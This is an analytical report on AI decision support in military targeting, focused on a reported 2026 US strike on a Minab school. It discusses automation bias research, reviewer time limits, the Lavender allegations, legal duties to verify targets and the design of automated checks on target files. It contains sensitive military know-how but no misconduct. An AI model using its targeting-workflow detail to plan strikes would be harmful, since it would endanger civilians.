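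*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested a task closer to a targeting decision. More than 500 participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one of them without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their choice in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The difficulty of the task and the brief display of the images probably made participants more willing to defer than an analyst who can look at a picture for as long as necessary.

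People can also trust a machine too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain with the help of an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust even when the aid did not deserve it. An interface that explains its mistakes may therefore make people more willing to use it without making them better at judging when they should.

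Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice, but the relationship isn't linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. If the same pattern holds in the armed forces, a short introductory course could leave a new user of a system like Maven at the stage where over-reliance is greatest.

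None of these studies tested trained targeting staff on a fielded system, so their percentages don't apply directly to military strike reviews. Military crews have made mistakes both by overlooking correct computer data and by trusting faulty systems. Crew members on the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending when their own computer showed otherwise, while the Gettysburg's crew trusted an IFF system that was failing.

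A review may be most dangerous when the software gives no warning, because reviewers see nothing on the screen to question. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

The change-detection software described earlier flagged 147 of 1,000 sites. Of the other 853, only 14 had changed use, so a site without a flag had a 1.6% chance of being out of date. If the software never runs this check, no site gets a flag and the chance stays at 6.8%. By these figures, a reviewer who wrongly believes the check exists would underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

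Telling reviewers to be more suspicious also makes them reject more valid targets. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who reject half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones let 50 errors through and lose 45 valid targets. More suspicious reviewers, who reject 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones, let only 20 errors through but lose 360 valid targets. Rejecting a valid strike on a fixed building usually just delays it, which does far less harm than striking a school, but failing to intercept an incoming missile could mean losing the ship it is aimed at.

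### A thousand targets in 24 hours

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. People could have spent much longer than that reviewing each target, because reviewers can work in parallel and start long before the strikes. For example, forty reviewers each working a 12-hour shift could spend an average of 29 minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a single day.

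Many of the targets were also old. According to Albergotti, US Central Command maintains a target list that the military has compiled over decades and that its lawyers scrutinise. A site on that list could have received days of review years before the war and only a brief check just before it began. The later check matters more for catching outdated records, because even a careful review in 2013 could not detect a change made in 2016.

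If five people each spent half an hour on every target, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 2,500 hours of work, or about 208 twelve-hour shifts. Formal vetting would be harder to fit in, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff allow agencies 10 working days for a routine response and 48 hours for an urgent one. At about 20 targets a session, 1,000 targets would need 50 sessions, though a command can justify larger batches. Almost all the targets must therefore have been vetted well before the attack, vetted in exceptionally large batches, or not formally vetted at all.

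The pace of targeting is a better indicator of how much review each target gets later in a war, because the prepared list runs down and staff have to find new targets. The reported average of about 340 targets a day would fill 17 ordinary vetting sessions. The number of new targets among them is not public.

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that time pressure affected the review, because the demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the period for finalising targets. Straight Arrow News, a US news site, cites a CNN report that senior commanders approved some targets despite warnings that the records were out of date. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

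The effect of time can be put in a simple model. Suppose a visible error takes a reviewer 10 minutes to find on average, and that the reviewer is equally likely to find it in any minute of searching. The chance of finding it within t minutes is then

1 − exp(−t/10)

A reviewer's chance of finding an error that the file reveals is 95% after 30 minutes, 13% after 86 seconds and 3% after 20 seconds. If the file doesn't reveal the error, the chance is zero however long the review lasts. Software that assembles a file in minutes could help if commanders used the hours it saves for checking, but they could also use those hours for more targets.

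Witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

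The military's general answer, which Admiral Cooper gave during the war, is that humans always make the final decisions. A 2023 Pentagon directive also requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, and it covers weapons that select targets for themselves, which is not how the Pentagon describes Maven. The witnesses doubted that human approval alone amounts to control, and Cooper's assurance can be entirely true without resolving that doubt.

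### Lavender

The best-known account of very short reviews is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. The article describes Lavender, a system Israel used in its war in Gaza to rate how likely people there were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 men.

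According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved sweeping use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said reviewers mainly checked whether the target was a man.

An error rate of 10% on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. If the sample behind that rate contained 300 names chosen at random, the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The measured rate also depends on who counted as a member. A tester who accepts a civil servant with loose ties to Hamas as a correct match will report fewer errors than one who doesn't.

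A 20-second check of this kind catches only one sort of mistake. If a Hamas member had given his old phone to his sister, a reviewer would notice the woman's voice, but if he had given it to his brother, the reviewer would approve the brother as a target. The officers said the system made errors over second-hand phones and shared names. These are association errors, which a reviewer can resolve only with other evidence about the person. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

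The Israeli army rejected much of this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and that the "system" was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Part of the dispute may be about wording, since the same software could be described as a database that combines sources or as a system that ranks people. But the two sides also disagree about a matter of fact, which is whether analysts generally examined each person independently.

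The six officers' accounts are somewhat more credible because they describe similar practices and because some of the officers defended the system. Outsiders can't check their identities, how many targets they handled or how typical their units were. The Guardian published the same testimonies after +972 shared them, so for most purposes the two reports are one source. The 10% and 20-second figures are serious allegations from people who say they did the work, but no independent inquiry has established either.

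### Civilian harm mitigation teams

Most reviewers check whether a military target is described correctly, while civilian harm mitigation teams start with the civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times, these teams map schools, clinics and homes, estimate how many people are likely to be there, and develop ways to attack with less risk to them. The Biden administration built up this work after the Kabul strike. Human Rights Watch lists such teams, along with the use of several intelligence sources, among the improvements US forces had made in recent years.

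These teams are useful largely because they bring in evidence that didn't pass through MIDB, as the sixth reviewer did in the earlier example. After consulting street maps, business listings or aid organisations, a team can put a school on the no-strike list or tell planners that a market is crowded in the morning and empty at night. These findings don't help if they stay in the team's own files, as analysts' remarks did in tools that weren't connected to the targeting database.

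The Pentagon cut these teams before the Iran war. Straight Arrow News reports that about 200 people once worked on civilian harm, some 30 of them at a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and that former staff told ProPublica the administration had eliminated around 90% of the mission. Most commands kept at most one adviser. The Los Angeles Times, citing people with direct knowledge, also reports a cut of roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command, which ran the war against Iran, went from ten people to one.

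Officials told the newspaper that none of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. They blamed the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so a target could easily go forward without one.

The larger team couldn't have checked everything at short notice either. At two hours a target and 12 hours a day, ten people would need about 17 days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need 167. In the weeks before a war, ten people could have checked a list of that size, or started with the sites closest to homes, but one person could have checked only a small part of it. Central Command later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

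## The strike on the school in Minab

Officials say the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab went through US target review listed as a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. Satellite images and witness accounts document the school and the attack on it. Nearly everything known about the decisions that led to the attack comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were describing an unpublished Pentagon investigation.

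### The school's separation from the base

In 2013 the school and a Revolutionary Guard base were part of one compound, according to satellite images described by Straight Arrow News. By 2016 a fence ran between them and the school had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that work on the separating walls and entrances appears to have been complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch, rows for assembly and play markings.

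Officials told the newspaper that the site had changed its purpose, so the old database entry may once have been correct. The images can't show exactly when it became outdated, because a building can hold classrooms for years before its yard is painted. By 2018 the entry was wrong, and a sharp enough overhead image could have revealed the error.

The school could also be found without secret intelligence. It operated openly, the officials said, and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings. A reviewer who checked what stood at the coordinates would have had a fair chance of finding the school, but one who searched for the naval facility by its recorded name might have found nothing to contradict the record.

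### The 2019 note and the later reviews

An intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and entered remarks about them in a digital tool. One person who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times article said the analyst did this in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official targeting database, and the information never reached military commanders. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed several years ago that the building appeared to be a school, and told one other person. This is probably the same analyst, though the published accounts don't confirm it.

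How serious the lost connection was depends on the exact wording of the note, which is not public. A remark such as "new wall and entrance on the north side" would have given a later reader a reason to look again, while "this is now a school" would have been enough to stop a strike.

Over the following years, people reviewed the same building several more times, but nobody updated the database. If there were four reviews, and each had an independent one-in-two chance of correcting the entry, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. A shared cause is therefore more likely than bad luck. The reviewers may have read the old entry before they looked at the picture. They may have seen the school but had no authority to change the entry, since only certain organisations could edit records on a given subject. Or they may have assumed that somebody else had already reported it. No public evidence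 favours one of these explanations over the others.

The repeated reviews could even have made the record look more reliable if software dated it from the last review rather than from the last time anyone confirmed what the site was used for.

Old imagery, which most accounts of the strike mention, doesn't explain the error by itself. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using images that nobody had updated in seven years. If the newest image on file really dated from early 2019, it could have shown a school, because the painted walls and the soccer pitch were already there. In that case, either the image lacked the necessary detail, or the people who used it weren't looking for signs of a school because the record already had a label for the building.

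Automated change detection would also have missed the separation if it had used a 2019 image as the baseline, because the separation was already complete by then. It would have needed an earlier baseline, such as the 2013 image.

### Selection for the first day

As the attack approached, Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's list. The Los Angeles Times, citing people involved in the investigation, reports that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and that it "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

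That description doesn't make clear whether Maven ranked the site highly by itself or staff picked it from a list that Maven had only sorted or displayed. In either case, a ranking by category would have given the school the same importance as a real naval facility, because the category came from the database.

Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike with outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report that Human Rights Watch summarises. Unlike the Belgrade coordinates, these probably led to the building that the record described, but the record was wrong about what the building was.

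Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of images during the final review.

The extent of the formal vetting is also unclear. Doctrine lets a commander skip this step, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to do so for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command vetted targets before the war, the Los Angeles Times reports, but the investigation has raised questions about whether combat leaders followed the vetting procedures. If the intelligence agencies voted on the Minab site, at least one of them had held a note since 2019 that contradicted the file, or could have found one. If they didn't vote, the final review depended mostly on people who had only the file.

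No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site, after the staffing cuts described earlier. The officials told Bloomberg it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions. That seems likely, since the school was in public listings.

### The missiles and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives at least one missile, while WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview with Jeremy Scahill of the investigative outlet Drop Site News, gives at least two direct hits. In Scahill's account, a preschool teacher heard a series of explosions. One shattered the windows, and another soon after brought down concrete. Her testimony is better evidence of repeated explosions than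 of how many missiles hit the school, because US forces were also attacking the base next door.

Counts of the dead vary more. Straight Arrow News quotes Iranian state media, and Human Rights Watch repeats the figure Iranian authorities gave The New York Times in the first days. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the toll that Minab's prosecutor announced as final in early April. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, the conflict research group Airwars, which spent months verifying victims' identities from open sources, gives its own count.

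| Count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian authorities, by mid-March | At least 175 | No figure |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 | 123, all aged 13 or younger |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts deserve the most weight, because the prosecutor itemised the victims and Airwars named them. Their totals differ by one. The prosecutor counted 120 pupils, while Airwars counted 123 children and may have included some who were not pupils. The prosecutor's list also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The pupils on his list include 73 boys, although several reports call the building a girls' school.

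### Competing explanations

Four accounts of the error have circulated, and each implies that a different check was missing.

| Account | How the error got through | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials, to Albergotti | Analysts failed to recognise the school or to record it | Regular searches of images and public sources, with a duty to correct the database |
| Officials in the Pentagon investigation, to Bloomberg | Some staff relied on Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence | A tested warning, or a clear statement that the software gives none |
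| CNN's sources | Commanders approved targets despite warnings that records were out of date | A rule that blocks such a target until somebody rechecks it |
| Palantir | The government supplied faulty data | A named owner for the quality of each record |

The first two accounts are compatible. Some people left a false entry uncorrected for years, and others later expected software to catch it. According to Albergotti's headline, humans and not AI were to blame, but the officials told Bloomberg that an "overreliance" on AI helped create the conditions for the error. The disagreement is partly about what it means for AI to be to blame. No public evidence supports the claim that a model mistook the school for a naval base, but the officials' account does support the claim that staff checked less because they trusted the software.

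The timing is another reason to give the officials more weight on this point. Albergotti published on March 18, when the Pentagon's investigation had just begun, and relied on former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. It was too soon to conclude, as he did, that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong". Bloomberg's later sources were directly involved in the investigation, but they were also anonymous, and people inside the Pentagon may find it easier to blame a vendor's product or an unpopular staffing cut than a colleague's decision. The Los Angeles Times and Straits Times articles that describe excessive reliance on AI are all Bloomberg reports, so they count as one line of evidence.

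Albergotti also claims that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, but he is referring to a hypothetical tool built and used for this purpose. In February, US forces already had software that could compare images and search documents, and the error still went undetected.

CNN's account is harder to reconcile with Bloomberg's. According to Straight Arrow News, three sources familiar with the decisions told CNN that targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of the three said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. If the systems did carry these warnings, it is odd that staff at the same command failed because they were waiting for warnings.

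Both could still be true. The warnings may have been in the intelligence databases, MIDB and MARS, but not on the Maven screen that staff were using, in which case someone needed to make them appear there. Senior commanders may have known that a batch of records was overdue for review while the people who prepared individual targets did not, in which case someone needed to pass the warning down the chain. Or the warnings may have covered other sites, and the decision to go ahead with old records may have contributed to the Minab strike only in a general way. If instead the same person saw a warning on the Minab record and approved it, better software would have helped only if it could block the process from continuing.

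The motive that CNN's sources gave, "expediency", makes sense given how long rechecking could take. Suppose 300 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and each needed four hours to recheck. The 1,200 hours of work would occupy forty reviewers for two and a half 12-hour shifts. A commander with a fixed launch date might accept the risk. But if the evidence for those 300 sites was ten years old and 1% of sites change use each year, about 29 of them would no longer be what the record said. This is hard to see when overriding the warnings one at a time, because each site seems very likely to match its record.

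Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true even if staff relied too heavily on the product. People familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that users of such tools often develop "operational understandings" that differ from the contractual terms. Even if a contract settles who has to pay for a correction, officers may still not know what the software has checked. The Pentagon, which trained the users, is responsible for any such misunderstanding, and the developer arguably is too if it knew what they believed.

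Dividing the blame into shares that add up to 100% is also a mistake. Suppose the strike could go ahead only if three independent checks all missed the error, and each check, done properly, would have caught it 80% of the time. Doing any one of them properly would have had an 80% chance of preventing the strike, and those three chances add up to 240%. A finding that analysts could have prevented the strike therefore does not weaken a finding that commanders or software designers could have prevented it too.

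The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This detail doesn't fit well with any of the other accounts, because a report of a person's whereabouts goes out of date in hours, much faster than a record of a building's function, which usually stays accurate for years. Both explanations could be true, since a tip that a commander was in the building would have seemed more believable if the database already listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. But none of Bloomberg's published accounts of the investigation mentions a commander. Until somebody publishes the intelligence, it remains possible that the strike had a different immediate cause from the one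 most reports describe.

### Whether Maven could have flagged the record

The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, has claimed that platforms of this kind can be set to flag old data. This is technically plausible, because if each fact has an observation date, the software only has to check whether the fact is older than a set limit. But the earlier sections explained why that date is often missing or misleading, and the Minab record illustrates the difficulty. People had reviewed the building repeatedly since 2019, so a five-year limit counted from the last review might not have flagged it. The same limit would have flagged it years before the war if counted from the last evidence that the navy used the building.

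No public evidence shows that anyone had configured Maven in this way. Some staff expected warnings, but that is weak evidence that a setting existed, because officials said it wasn't clear where the expectation came from. CNN's report is better evidence that some system held such warnings, but it doesn't place them in Maven. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the February version lacked at least these.

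Who is responsible depends partly on how Maven handled old data. If it had a setting for old data and Central Command left it off, the failure was in configuration, and the records of who set up the system should show it. If the setting was on but used the wrong date, the designers and the database owners share responsibility. If there was no setting, somebody bought and deployed a targeting platform without asking for one, although the weaknesses of the underlying database had been public since at least 2020.

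### The legal duty to verify

Human Rights Watch explains that customary law requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The rule also appears in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

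The Protocol adds that in case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a school is not in military use. Under a related rule in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, added in the July 2023 revision, commanders presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. An outdated record weakens both protections. If a file lists a school as a naval facility, that information indicates a military objective, and a commander who reads only the file has no reason to doubt it. Whether the presumption applies then depends on whether the commander had a reason to question the record.

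The UN mission published its findings on September 17, 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, it concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Reuters reports that the mission said the United States had aimed at the school building while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

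The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, so the building was the intended point of impact. It did not find that those who aimed at the building knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, which is accurate only in the sense that the United States meant to hit the building. On the law, the mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is normal for a fact-finding mission and is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need.

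A lawyer for the Pentagon could defend the strike with two points from a committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal. In 2000, the committee considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the Belgrade embassy bombing, because another agency had given them wrong information. US commanders in 2026 also received wrong information from another agency. The committee also wrote that a few failures among many strikes don't necessarily mean that an attacker's precautions are inadequate in general, and in 2026 there were more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

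These arguments are less persuasive for Minab than for Belgrade. The school was a fixed building that had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade, and the United States chose the date of the attack, so it largely created its own time pressure. The law allows commanders to consider the military value of surprise, but an internet and image search of ten minutes per site would have taken only about 167 hours for 1,000 targets, or 14 twelve-hour shifts. It is hard to argue that this was not feasible for the US military. If CNN's account of this record is right, commanders also had a specific reason for doubt that their predecessors in 1999 did not have.

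Whether the strike was carried out "recklessly", as the mission put it, depends on the same fact. Someone who wrongly believes that software has checked a record is careless, but isn't obviously aware of a substantial risk. It is much closer to reckless to read a warning that the record is out of date and approve the strike anyway. Even then, the person might have taken the warning to mean that the building was empty or the unit had moved, rather than that the site was now a school. An inquiry would need to find out how the warning was worded and who read it.

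Lawyers can also dispute whether the strike was an indiscriminate attack. That term often describes an attack that is not directed at a specific military objective, such as the shelling of a whole town, and here the attacker chose one building and hit it. One answer is that a force that makes no serious effort to find out what a building is has not meaningfully directed its attack at a military objective. This reading is plausible, but it comes closer to punishing poor verification in itself, and not every court would accept it. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. The United States is not a party to that statute.

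Iran has duties too. According to Straight Arrow News, Amnesty International called the strike unlawful and said the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions, but it also said Iranian authorities should move civilians away from military sites where feasible. Putting a school beside an active base endangers its pupils, but an attacker must still verify the target because it decides which building to hit.

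The US government has not answered these arguments in detail. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have been responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks" (The National, *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says*, 2026). In June he said that "nobody" had purposefully attacked the school, and on July 14 he said that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. The White House and the State Department rejected the UN report, according to AP, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it. A senior official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians", which denies deliberate killing but does not address the mission's finding of inadequate verification.

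The public denials also conflict with what officials have said privately. Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and a preliminary internal review reached the same conclusion by early March. WBOI reports that NPR has confirmed this preliminary finding.

### The unpublished investigation

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the investigation in April, one person told Bloomberg, and it then went to Central Command for review. Officials have since described it as nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still calls it ongoing. CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review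 into Iran school strike*.

In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon personnel that the report would not come out until after the November 3 midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article. The elections passed without a known release. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed. The site is generally a weak source on the war, but no later publication appears to contradict it.

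Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon for answers. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to him on October 8 with questions about civilian casualties. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Negotiators were still working on the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

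One weakness of the House wording is that the 30 days begin only when the Pentagon declares the investigation complete. The wording also requires delivery to a committee, which might receive a classified version that the public never sees. Public releases after earlier US accidents have varied. The Navy released a redacted report on the Gettysburg, while the full report on the Kabul strike remains classified.

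A few records would settle most of the dispute over Minab. The database's edit history would show who reviewed the building after 2019 and what dates they entered. The 2019 note would show whether the analyst wrote "school" or only described a wall. Maven's logs, if they are detailed enough, would show whether a warning reached the screen, who opened the file and how long they kept it open. The approval record would show which commander signed, and whether anyone had vetted the site in the weeks before. Investigators with these records could tell whether nobody saw a warning or somebody overrode it, which outsiders relying on anonymous accounts cannot do.

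## Automated checks on a target file

Public business listings and satellite images contradicted the record for the Minab site, but there is no sign that anyone checked the record against them in the final review. Software could run that check on every finished target file and look for reasons to reject it.

Such a check was missing partly because the US military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, as Albergotti reports, and not to re-examine fixed sites that already have a label. An automated check would compare old and new images and alert a reviewer if it found a change, without waiting for a reviewer to notice an anomaly.

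### From claims to contradictions

Suppose staff propose striking the depot from the truck example. The first step is to list every claim that, if false, would make the strike unlawful or pointless.

| Claim | Basis in the file | Other places to look | Possible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building stands at these coordinates | Last month's satellite image | A second image, a street map | The point falls on the neighbouring plot |
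| A missile battalion uses it | Database entry, last checked in 2013 | Recent images, intercepts, business listings | A haulage firm advertises at the address |
| No protected site lies within the weapon's reach | No-strike list | Street maps, aid organisations' lists | A clinic has opened next door |
| Nobody inside is a civilian | None; staff inferred it from the battalion | Recent images, listings | Office workers arrive every morning |

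The last claim is easy to miss because nobody wrote it down. A program that reads only database fields would skip it, so the designers must either add such claims by hand for each type of target or have a language model infer them.

The software then finds the date and origin of each claim. It counts copies of the same entry as a single source and treats a claim without an observation date as unverified.

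The next check is a search for contradictions. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for a system that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. The search should start from the coordinates, not the recorded name, and it needs a radius because the pin for a business may be a street away from its door. In a town with two schools per km², a circle with a 100 m radius around a random point contains a school about 6% of the time, and one with a 300 m radius about 43%. A wider radius therefore catches more schools whose pins are badly placed, but it also produces more false alerts.

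A search of public listings that finds no school at a site is weak evidence that the site isn't a school. Suppose 2% of the sites on a target list are really schools, and public listings include 60% of schools. If the search finds no school, the chance that the site is one falls only from 2% to 0.8%.

In the last step, the software blocks the file or sends it to a person. The reviewer needs to see the contradictory item, with its date and its distance from the aim point, because a risk score of 0.6 doesn't show what to look at. The reviewer also needs a list of the searches that returned no usable data. Without it, they can't distinguish a site where a clear image from last week showed no contradiction from one that has been under cloud since the autumn.

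Public sources can be wrong too. A school may have closed years ago, or an army may have registered its barracks as a school to protect them. A listing that contradicts the target file is a good reason to hold the target until someone has looked at it, but not to delete it automatically.

### What changed after Minab

A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". The functions also flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and the person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

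The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets, and has tightened the rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. 72news.ru relays the same Bloomberg report through a Russian news agency, so it isn't independent confirmation.

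These changes address most of the steps above. Open sources matter most because they supply evidence that didn't pass through the targeting database. The published accounts don't give a maximum age for the evidence, so it is hard to tell how strict the new refresh rules are.

The remark about anomalies is weak evidence that the functions work. It comes from one unnamed person and doesn't include how many files were checked or how many anomalies were real errors. A checker that wrongly flags 10% of sound files would flag 100 anomalies on a list of 1,000 targets that contained no errors. No error rates for these functions appear to be public, and the published accuracy figures for Maven measure object recognition, not file checking. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, but it covers experiments from long before the new functions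 existed.

According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can't correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. Suppose Maven flags the depot, and a reviewer confirms that a haulage firm has moved in and drops the target. The database will still list a missile battalion unless someone also corrects it, and the next team to draw up a target list will start from that entry. The analyst's 2019 note on the Minab site was lost in much the same way. A confirmed contradiction should therefore go to the organisation allowed to edit the record, and the site should stay blocked until that organisation replies.

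Pentagon officials also stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. If so, the new functions warn people but don't block a target file. Some defence officials and experts still privately think the chance of another strike like the one in Minab is high, according to 72news.ru.

### Errors that the checker shares with the file

A checker that uses the same database as the target file cannot detect that the database is out of date. Suppose that 20 files in 1,000 are wrong, 12 because the database is out of date and 8 because somebody made a slip, such as copying the wrong coordinates. The checker might catch 80% of the slips, or about 6, which is about a third of all the errors. It would miss all 12 errors caused by outdated entries, the kind that led to the Minab strike.

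Consulting more systems doesn't help if they have all copied the same MIDB entry. Designers can reduce this problem by requiring at least one source from outside the intelligence databases for each important claim, although such a source may not exist for a remote radar station.

The checker can also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. If one language model drafts the summary in a target file and later checks it, it may misread an ambiguous translation the same way both times. Giving the checker the original documents instead of the summary helps. Using a different model also helps, although two models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. Some checks don't need a language model, since ordinary code can measure the distance from the aim point to every school on a map.

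A second checker can catch wrong files that the first one misses, but it also adds false alerts. Suppose the first one catches 16 of the 20 wrong files and flags 98 of the 980 sound ones. If a second checker has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first's, it will find about 3 of the remaining 4 wrong files and flag another 88 sound ones. If it tends to miss the same files as the first, it will catch hardly any of those 4, and staff will still get most of the extra false alerts.

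### Sixteen true alerts and 98 false ones

A checker with those rates, which catches 80% of wrong files and raises false alerts on 10% of correct ones, would be fairly good. On the 1,000 files, it would raise 114 alerts, 14% of them correct. Of the 886 files without an alert, 4 would be wrong, so a file that passes has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, down from 2% before the check.

Tests that rarely make errors individually can together produce many false alerts. If a checker runs ten independent tests on each file, and each test wrongly flags 1% of fault-free files, about 9.6% of fault-free files will get at least one alert. With fifty tests, the share rises to 39%. Each new test looks harmless when its designer examines it alone, so such systems tend to produce more false alerts over time.

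At four hours per alert, 114 alerts take 456 hours of work, or a little over 11 hours for a team of forty. At the wartime pace of about 340 targets a day, the checker would raise about 39 alerts daily, enough work for 13 people on twelve-hour shifts. A military can provide that staff if it plans for it, but a command that installs the software without them will have a backlog of alerts by the second day.

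Staff who find that six alerts in seven are false may begin to dismiss them unread. This has long been a problem in medicine. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were correct because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but clinicians who get used to overriding alerts also override ones that do matter.

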